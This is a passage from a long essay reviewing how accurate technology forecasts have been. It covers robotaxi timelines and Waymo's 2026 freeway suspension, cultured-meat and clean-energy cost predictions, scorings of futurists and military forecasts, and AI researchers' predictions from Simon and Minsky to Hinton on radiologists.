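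Other sceptics concluded too soon that they had been right. In January 2024 a Los Angeles Times column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), said the doubters had been proved right because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. Those robotaxis belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and one of them had dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors closed the service for good in December 2024, but Waymo kept growing.

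### Waymo in late 2026

Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. It has 4,488 vehicles, so each one averages about 16 rides a day. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, which means many of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

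Freeways have been harder for Waymo. It began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 and had them in five of its 13 service areas by late 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). In May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company paused the rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June and began restoring the service in late July. On 5 November three cars entered another construction closure, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

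California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Two further recalls then covered the entire fleet, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The taxis still run on city streets.

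### Why it took longer

Rare situations take most of the work in developing a self-driving car. This delayed the whole industry, and the freeway trouble is a late example. In the same 2017 talk in which he promised sleep at the wheel within two years, Musk said that a car that works 99.9% of the time is not good enough if the remaining 0.1% are crashes. At Waymo's present volume, one failure in a thousand rides would mean 500 failures a week. A test drive consists almost entirely of ordinary traffic, so a prototype can look nearly finished before its developers have found most of the unusual cases.

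Some of those cases appear only once a fleet is large. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that this is safe. That worked in small power cuts. On 20 December 2025, much of San Francisco lost power. The cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo had to pause the service.

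Proving that the cars are safe also takes a long time. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 die in crashes, or one for every 80 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 5% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death, so even a record with no deaths proves little about the risk of death until a company has driven about that far. Kothari notes that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million miles. It passed 240 million driverless miles only in 2026. Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner, but no company had nearly enough evidence about either when executives were promising self-driving cars for 2020.

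Regulation explains less about the missed dates than executives implied in their caveats. Musk often made his dates subject to regulatory approval, and California does require permits that Tesla lacks. But Texas had far fewer restrictions, and Tesla still kept safety monitors in its Austin cars until 2026 because it didn't trust its own system enough to remove them. In California, regulators mostly stepped in after something went wrong on the road.

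The last obstacle is the cost of each new city. Robotaxis still need workers, which reduces the savings expected from removing the driver. Brooks lists remote staff, cleaners, workers who plug the cars in, and freelancers who get around $20 for errands such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Companies also spend months driving a new district with people at the wheel before opening there. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand in 2025, added two cities that year, and was earning about $350 million a year by the end of it. Although software can spread to every car overnight, as Musk assumed in 2019, companies still have to set up depots, hire staff and test locally in each new city.

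## Studies that scored many forecasts at once

Brooks's list of executives' predictions covers only self-driving cars. Other researchers have collected dozens or hundreds of forecasts and scored them by a set rule. Differences in where they looked for forecasts and what they counted as a success explain much of why 11% of forecasts came true in one study and 76% in another.

### When cultured meat would be on sale

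Producers grow cultured meat from animal cells in tanks, without slaughtering an animal. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan (2021) collected 273 public predictions about it for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He took 186 from a *Mother Jones* magazine article, most of which came from cultured meat companies and a handful of researchers. Another 11 came from a charity evaluator, and he found the remaining 76 himself.

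Cultured meat was first sold on 19 December 2020, when a private members' club in Singapore served chicken nuggets from the American company Eat Just. The nuggets were about 70% cultured meat, and the company lost money on them. By January 2022, 90 predictions about cultured meat being on the market had reached their deadlines. Ten were right. The other 80 were wrong, and all of them had expected more cultured meat on sale than there was. Around 20 predictions about price, mass production and other kinds of meat had also failed by then.

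The fact that all 80 errors were in the same direction is weaker evidence of optimism than it seems, because a prediction that a product will be on sale by 2018 can fail only if the product is late. The failure rate is better evidence. If companies had named dates they were as likely to beat as to miss, about half of their predictions should have come true in time, but only 11% did.

Even that figure is generous, because three of the successful predictions were only that cultured meat was "at least" some number of years away. In 2017, for example, Mark Post of the Dutch company Mosa Meat said he was at least three years from selling a product. Taken literally, such a statement stays true even if the product never arrives. Without those three, the score is 7 out of 87, or 8%. Another success was Eat Just's announcement in December 2020 that it would sell its nuggets that week. Nobody in the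 collection correctly predicted a sale more than seven years ahead.

A count of hits and misses doesn't show how late the meat was. Dullaghan printed nine failures that he had picked at random, and four of them allow a slip ratio measured to the sale in Singapore:

| Forecast | Years allowed | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Kosnik, scientist, June 2006: a processed meat product within five years, given funding | 5 | 2.9 |
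| Jason Matheny of the non-profit New Harvest, August 2009: cultured mince could be commercial within ten years | 10 | 1.1 |
| Eat Just, February 2018: a first product in shops at the end of the year | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Eat Just, February 2019: chicken nuggets in Asia this year | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Matheny's forecast was off by 16 months over ten years, which is good compared with forecasts for fusion or self-driving cars. Kosnik made his forecast conditional on funding and aggressive research. New Harvest, founded in 2004, had raised only about $7.5 million by 2021, so his condition probably wasn't met and his forecast arguably shouldn't count.

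Dullaghan acknowledges weaknesses in his collection. He did not search systematically, much of the wording was vague, and few people said how confident they were. Companies also repeated themselves, so the 90 predictions represent far fewer than 90 independent opinions, and people who thought the technology hopeless may never have published a date. The definition of a sale was also loose. Volunteers in Singapore tried to buy the nuggets for him and failed, and the club told them it had ten portions a week, for takeaway only. Under a stricter definition that required a product an ordinary shopper could buy, hardly any predictions would have counted as correct. These problems make the exact percentage unreliable, but only a very different set of predictions would bring it from 11% to near half.

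### The sceptics' turn

In 2022 Rethink Priorities published its own forecast, based on the estimates of six people. Together they gave a 9% chance that producers would sell more than 50 million tonnes of cultured meat in 2051, about a tenth of the meat and seafood the world produces today. Three years later, two specialists reviewed the forecast for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, and both thought it was too pessimistic.

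One of them, the forecaster David Manheim, considered the method sound but the result misleading (Manheim (2025), *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*). Two of the six people had put the chance above 40%, which the combined figure did not show. Rethink Priorities had combined the answers with a geometric mean, which gives low numbers a lot of weight. The ordinary average of 1% and 49% is 25%, but their geometric mean is 7%. One table given to the panel overstated the price of an ingredient a thousandfold, although Dullaghan doubted that it mattered much. Manheim's main objection was that the cost studies behind the forecast dealt with cheap meat for the mass market. He thinks cultured meat could first become profitable as a luxury, such as foie gras or salmon, and then get cheaper, as electric cars did.

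The other reviewer, a biologist who works in the field, pointed out that by 2025 regulators had approved at least eight cultured products, total funding had passed $3 billion, and producers claimed costs below $20 per kilogram.

These reviews are opinions about a forecast that is still open, so they can't show that the sceptics were wrong. Manheim himself expects the sceptics to be right that production will stay under 100,000 tonnes in 2031, and he agrees that the industry's near-term dates had little support. Dullaghan had said that a public demonstration of production above 1,000 tonnes within two years would change his mind, but three years later nobody had given one.

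Even the claimed costs are above what the companies forecast. In March 2018 the American firm Memphis Meats aimed to cut its production costs to $3 to $4 a pound by 2021, or roughly $7 to $9 per kilogram. A cost of just under $20 per kilogram in 2025 would still be more than twice that. So the companies have been too optimistic about the first ten or fifteen years, though their critics may be too pessimistic about the next twenty-five. Manheim also worries that the gloomy forecast was partly self-fulfilling, like Moore's but in the opposite direction, because it discouraged donors.

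### Energy costs that fell faster than experts expected

Forecasts of clean energy costs have mostly been too pessimistic. The most careful comparison is by Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with what experts and formulas would have predicted.

The expert forecasts came from elicitations, surveys in which researchers ask specialists for a future cost and a range around it. In one formula, Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In the other, a generalised form of Moore's law, it falls by a fixed percentage every year. Meng and colleagues projected costs with each formula from an earlier date, using only the data available then.

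Both the experts' and the formulas' middle forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost in five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research centres involved. The formulas came closer. Their ranges were meant to contain the true cost nine times in ten, and did so much more often than the experts' ranges, so the experts were overconfident as well as too pessimistic about costs.

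This design is fairer than counting product launches, because a cost forecast can turn out too high or too low. But six technologies is a very small sample, and the longest forecast covered only ten years. The six are also related. Meng and colleagues think costs fell so fast because policies, social pressure and markets changed across the whole energy sector at once. If so, the five pessimistic errors are largely the same error, just as the nuclear forecasts of the 1970s all depended on the same assumption about electricity demand.

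Extending a sound trend can still give a wrong forecast, as wind power shows. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* found that, over five years in the late 2010s, the cost of onshore wind in the United States fell by 35% to 46% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, two to four times as fast as its long-term trend. Wind experts the laboratory surveyed in 2015 had not predicted this, and extending the long-term trend would have missed it too.

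The International Energy Agency, which also expected too little nuclear capacity for 2020, is the best-known pessimist about solar power. For years its main scenario had the world's yearly solar installations levelling off near their current rate, while the real figure kept climbing. By the 2020s the world was installing several times as much each year as the outlooks of the early 2010s had projected. The agency's forecasts were conditional, since its scenarios assumed only the policies that governments had adopted or announced. That is a fair defence for any single edition, but governments added new policies every year, and the agency could have allowed for more of them. Other energy modellers built pessimism in more directly by setting a floor on the cost of solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors.

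The largest error was in forecasts of battery prices. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, and the IEA expected much the same. Prices had reached that level by 2024, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, so the typical expert was wrong by about 25 years. The forecasts varied widely, and a single curve through them explains only about half of the variation, so some of the 1,100 must have been much more accurate.

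Battery prices have closely followed Wright's law, falling 28% with each doubling of cumulative production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* also reports that production has grown by 60% a year, and projects a price of $27 in 2050. Four more doublings would lower the price from $100 to $27 (100 × 0.72⁴), which would take only six years at 60% annual growth. The projection therefore allows for growth to slow drastically, yet it is still far below what the experts expected.

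Such formulas also work for technologies other than batteries. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six of them on 62 technologies, and Wright's law forecast costs best. But Wright's law needs a production record, which new technologies lack. One solution is to ask experts an easier question than what a technology will cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a technology is and how much each unit has to be adapted to its site. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. When Sievert and colleagues tested this on solar and wind power in 2024, between 83% and 100% of the projected range overlapped with the actual costs. So the experts understood the technologies but were bad at turning that understanding into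 cost forecasts.

Forecasters have been slow to correct the bias. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) still describes many published cost forecasts as too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

Most of these forecasters had little to gain from predicting a low price. The IEA sells no solar panels, and a specialist doesn't attract investors by answering a researcher's survey. The difference in interests could explain why the cultured meat companies were too optimistic and the energy experts too pessimistic, but so could the difference in what they were forecasting. The companies were predicting when a new product would first reach customers, whereas the energy experts were predicting the price of something that factories already made in bulk. Forecasts of solar costs by solar manufacturers would help to separate the two explanations, but none of these studies scored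 manufacturers separately.

### Steve Ballmer on a rival's phone

A commercial interest can also push a forecast down. When Ballmer gave the iPhone "no chance" of a significant market share in 2007, Microsoft was selling software for competing phones, so he had a reason to belittle Apple's product. How wrong he was depends on which market one measures, but he was too pessimistic. "Industry leaders are too optimistic" is therefore too simple a rule, because what matters is whose product the leader is discussing. This is only one remark, though, and people remember it because it was wrong.

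Ballmer was also speaking in public. In the 1990s Microsoft's leaders wrote memos to each other about the internet, which later became public through a legal case against the company. The most famous is Bill Gates's "The Internet Tidal Wave" of 1995. In these memos, the leaders took seriously the possibility that the web browser would become a platform for other software and make Windows less important, which is roughly what happened. The memos contain few dates, so nobody can score them properly. But the leaders had strong commercial reasons to hope they were wrong, and they weren't writing to impress anyone.

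### Futurists and science fiction writers

General futurists forecast many technologies at once and usually have no product to sell except their books. One of the most respected of these books is *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the innovations on the list using a five-point scale: "bingo", "okay", "not yet", "oops" and "what?". About 45% of the innovations had an average rating of "okay" or better, which counted as correct. The experts gave high ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts into homes. They gave the lowest to human hibernation and to the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

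Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted Albright's marks and asked how many successes Kahn and Wiener had expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, an ambiguous statement. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. That means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. They must therefore have thought everything on the main list was more than 83% likely. If they expected more than 90 successes and got 45, they were too optimistic by a factor of two. Muehlhauser concedes that the book elsewhere denies making predictions, and that without a poll of other experts from 1967 we can't tell how hard the 100 forecasts were.

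Arb Research, a consultancy, scored three writers whom nobody had chosen for their accuracy. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work and describes it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", looked them up and got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and ignored their novels. It marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how far it had departed from what people believed at the time. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

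| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, without ambiguous | Same share, hard predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein did badly, and several of his successes were predictions such as no time travel.

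Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. He was arguing that long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention, so he had a reason to want that answer. He admits that others might read the same numbers differently. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. If the ambiguous cases count as failures, the three writers' combined score drops from 44% to 37%.

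A small test suggests that scores depend partly on who does the marking. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and mark the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using the same rules. The model and Arb gave the same mark to seven of the ten predictions they had both identified, and Spicer's marks were generally harsher.

### Three scores for Ray Kurzweil

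One forecaster's scores can vary widely. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers later marked both sets. According to Karnofsky, about as many of the 2009 predictions were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. The 2019 predictions did much worse, with 52% marked false outright and nearly three failures for every success. The 34 volunteers who marked the 2019 set could rate a prediction "weakly true" if it was partly right. One of Kurzweil's best marks was for predicting that society would still have an underclass. The volunteers who marked his predictions about virtual reality, such as a fully convincing sense of touch, agreed that they were false.

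Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and including another 12 that were off by only a year or two. About 7% of the predictions on the list they cite hold up when each is read as written. Part of the gap comes from predictions that make several claims at once. If three of four claims in a sentence come true, a lenient grader may treat the prediction as nearly right, while a strict one marks it wrong.

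Other people in Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which was compiled without regard to their accuracy, score just as poorly under the strict reading. Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) gets about 10%, and roughly the first half of Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997) gets 3%. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists and still expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020. Dixon saw correctly that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

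Most of these errors are optimistic, and some predicted dates have been pushed back, as Musk's have. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was 13 years away instead of ten. *Futurism's Track Record* also concludes that such forecasts are often too optimistic about timing, and that they are poor guides to which workable inventions will sell. These forecasters weren't financing factories, so a commercial stake can't be the only cause of optimism.

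### Military technology and the highest score

The best result comes from an American army study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). It examined 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average score was 0.76.

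Several of Kott and Perconti's choices made it easier for forecasts to score well. They left out statements that were too vague to score, which is reasonable but removes some of the worst forecasting. They also judged whether a technology was ready, rather than whether it was in use. They counted a forecast as entirely true if any developed country had a tested system, had one on sale or was using one experimentally. By that rule, the blind man's solo ride in 2015 would have fulfilled Brin's forecast about self-driving cars.

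The list even contains opposite forecasts. One was that aircraft would carry laser weapons able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that no laser weapons would be available on aircraft or on the ground. At least one of them was bound to come true or come close.

Other choices made it harder for forecasts to score well. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available", and they scored the forecasts two years before they were due. It is hard to say how far these effects cancel out. Both men held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which spends money on long-term research, and they concluded that long-term forecasts are a useful guide for such spending. Their stake in that conclusion doesn't prove bias, but it is a reason to treat their scoring as cautiously as forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome.

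### Why the percentages differ so much

Here are the main scores side by side:

| Forecasts | Number | Share right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultured meat on the market | 90 | 11% | On sale somewhere by the date |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 105 | about 24% | True or weakly true |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 389 | 44% | Correct, leaving out 69 ambiguous cases |
| Kahn and Wiener for 2000 | 100 | 45% | Average mark of "okay" or better |
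| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | 76% | Average credit, for a system ready anywhere |

The scoring rule alone can change a score substantially, so these scores shouldn't be read as a ranking of forecasters. Kott and Perconti got 0.76 by averaging the marks, 81% by counting every forecast that was at least half true, and 89% by counting every forecast that pointed to a promising line of research. Counting only forecasts that were more than half true gives 59 out of 81, or 73%.

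The margin of error allowed for dates matters as much. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast time, early or late. A ten-year forecast therefore succeeded if the event took between seven and thirteen years. Matheny's forecast for cultured meat, which took a little over eleven, failed Dullaghan's test but would pass this one. Even with this allowance, only 38 to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, and 14% of those that looked further ahead. The military forecasts looked 20 to 29 years ahead yet got the highest score of all, probably because they could come true at any time before 2020, whereas Fye and colleagues required the event to come near the forecast date.

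The difficulty of the questions also varies, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his public bets, largely by betting that other people's dramatic predictions would fail. That takes judgement, but it doesn't require him to foresee anything new. In another study that Kott and Perconti describe, a panel in 1981 said which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years and which would not, and got 13 right. The panel had an easier task than Asimov, although its score sounds better. Random guessing would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about once in 20 attempts, but it would not produce a prediction like Asimov's that people would read documents on a telephone.

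Accuracy seems to depend partly on the technology. The military forecasts about sensors, communications and other ways of handling information scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list, where about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of the rest. He suggested that by 1967 anyone could see computers steadily getting better and cheaper, and forecasters only had to assume this would continue. That fits the success of Wright's law. It also explains how forecasters can go wrong by expecting the same pace in other fields, as Kurzweil did almost everywhere, including in medicine.

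A low share of correct forecasts doesn't by itself prove systematic optimism, because most of these studies had no way to record the opposite error. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 can't be too pessimistic, and the percentages leave out technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation of their study. An army may lose a war to an enemy weapon that nobody forecast, which is worse than wasting some money preparing for one that never arrives.

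## Predictions by AI researchers, 1957 to 2016

The oldest AI forecasts come mostly from university researchers, so their record is better evidence about AI as a field than about company leaders.

### The famous forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs. According to Simon (1998), their ten-year chess forecast was one of four predictions they made at a meeting of operations researchers in 1957 and published the next year. The published forecast included the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition". They were extrapolating from existing programs. In the passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they mention computers that designed small electric motors, composed music and played "a pretty fair game of checkers", but were programmed with only the rudiments of chess.

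The forecast missed its deadline because chess programs were too weak, not because of the rules. According to AGIRecord, a website that lists AI forecasts, the strongest programs were still well below master level in 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It never held the title, which is open only to people, so we can count the forecast as fulfilled, 30 years late, only because of its clause about the rules.

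Simon and Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, the slip ratio is 3.9. By a stricter standard, the forecast came true only in the 2020s, and the ratio is above 6.

Simon's boldest forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He thinks people exaggerate its boldness, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But even if machines could do every job, people might keep the ones in which machines had the smallest advantage. The context therefore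 moderates Simon's forecast about which jobs would be automated, but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

Marvin Minsky's predictions were vaguer. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, which ended in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Whether today's AI meets that description is a matter of opinion, but it comes much closer than anything built in the 1990s, a generation after his prediction.

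| Forecast | Years allowed | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 10 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer proves an important new theorem | 10 | 1996 at the earliest | at least 3.9 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 20 | Not yet | at least 3.3 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | about 30 | Arguably the 2020s | about 2 |

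The table leaves out the 1970 forecast in *Life* magazine that Minsky denied having made. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky recalled that he had actually agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who gave a range of four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky expressing that view before 1981, so hindsight may have influenced his recollection. But nobody disputes what Minsky wrote in 1967, and that is enough to show that he was too optimistic.

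In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development of science in 1978. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. In the eight years between the two forecasts, his predicted date moved 16 years later.

### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser examined the view that AI has been repeatedly overhyped and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. He read several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many forecasts. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from their earlier mistakes.

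The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task, such as configuring computer orders. Some of these made money. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated from computing power. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn each other what would happen if they promised too much again. On this account, the field made one big mistake about human-level AI instead of repeating it every decade, and a single mistake by a small group of colleagues is weak evidence for a general rule.

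It is unclear how many researchers shared Simon's and Minsky's hopes, even during the peak. Most early publications give no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

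Some of the period's more cautious estimates were also too early. An Air Force study group thought it would be 1980 before machines could do much thinking of military significance on their own.

The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a survey from 1972, because it didn't depend on who chose to publish. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

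| Answer | Share | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | none |

About three in five respondents were too optimistic. The rest were right that it would take more than 50 years, though that answer, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, could not have proved too optimistic. The survey also came at the end of the peak, when some disappointment had probably set in. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005, and the much larger ones came in the 2020s.

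Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the hype at the time. He thinks he might have after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly talking to optimists. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have come to agree with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI, which he considers largely correct. He admits that this is a guess made with hindsight. He proposed no correction factor for current forecasts and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the old ones.

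### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. Some cases required judgement. For example, "within thirty years" means 15 years if read as a range and 30 if read as an end date.

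They then tested two popular theories about why such forecasts are poor. The first was that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. The forecasts didn't fit this theory. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death. The second theory was that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, near enough to make their work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. The forecasts fit the second theory better. Of the 62 forecasts by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts.

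Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among expert forecasts weak evidence on its own. They were more troubled that expert forecasts showed much the same pattern as non-expert forecasts and 15 forecasts that had already failed. They inferred that experts were probably guessing in the same way as everyone else. That would not be surprising, since people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback. They also argued that people can predict progress fairly well when it needs only work and money, but not when it needs new ideas. Many forecasters had only worked out when computers would match the brain's processing power, without showing that human-level AI needed no new ideas.

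The comparison with failed forecasts is weaker evidence against the predictions than it seems. The 15 failed forecasts are among the 95 predictions, so some resemblance is inevitable. No human-level AI existed in 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed had necessarily failed, as with fusion. The remaining 80 were still open, and a forecast made in 2010 that put AI 16 to 25 years away does not fall due until between 2026 and 2035. A constant predicted wait is a bad sign only if people keep repeating it as the years go by.

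Critics have also questioned the collection itself. MIRI, the research institute whose staff and contractors assembled it, acknowledged that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a date. Muehlhauser found that only five of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version were by the earliest AI scientists, so the collection provides little evidence about the period of greatest optimism. The collectors moved in the same circles as many of the forecasters, and Muehlhauser suspected that people from the machine learning community would have found different forecasts.

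This selection makes the collection a poor guide to what AI researchers believed. The selection matters less when judging how far to trust published forecasts, because today's also come from people who chose to speak.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's 2016 remark is a better test than most because it concerned one profession and had a date. Hinton was a professor in Toronto but had also worked for Google since 2013, so he was partly an industry figure. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other prominent AI researchers and neither objected. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to a slightly paraphrased version in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*

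As Gans points out, Hinton was an expert on whether AI could read scans, but not on whether people should stop training radiologists.

The capability claim was wrong for 2021. Most radiology software looks for one condition in one type of image, so a hospital needs a different model for every question. A radiologist has to notice whatever is in the image, including things nobody asked about. The models can be good at their single task. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes one that detects prostate cancer with an AUC of 89%, meaning that, given one patient with cancer and one without, it gives the higher risk score to the one with cancer 89% of the time.

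General-purpose AI models have recently come much closer to matching radiologists. An Indian laboratory tested them on a set of difficult cases called Radiology's Last Exam. In September 2025, the best model diagnosed about 30% correctly, against 83% for qualified radiologists. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, overtaking trainees, who had scored 45% (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

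In 2026 the laboratory ran a new version with 200 cases, which The Decoder described in *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The best model was almost as accurate as the radiologists. The main score also deducted points for confident mistakes but not for admitting ignorance. On that score, the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model got 758. AI companies have released stronger models since.

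The slip ratio for Hinton's capability claim is at least 2 against his five-year figure, but will be only just over 1 against his ten-year figure if AI surpasses radiologists soon. That is a much better result than the forecast's reputation suggests.

The employment claim did far worse. Hinton compared a working radiologist to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" but hasn't looked down. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate that the number of active American radiologists has since grown by about 10%. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. In 2025 hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology. Training often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016,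 the supply of new radiologists would have run out in the early 2020s, during a shortage.

*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) also reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 imaging technologists. This is weaker evidence against Hinton's prediction, because technologists take the scans and he was talking about the doctors who read them.

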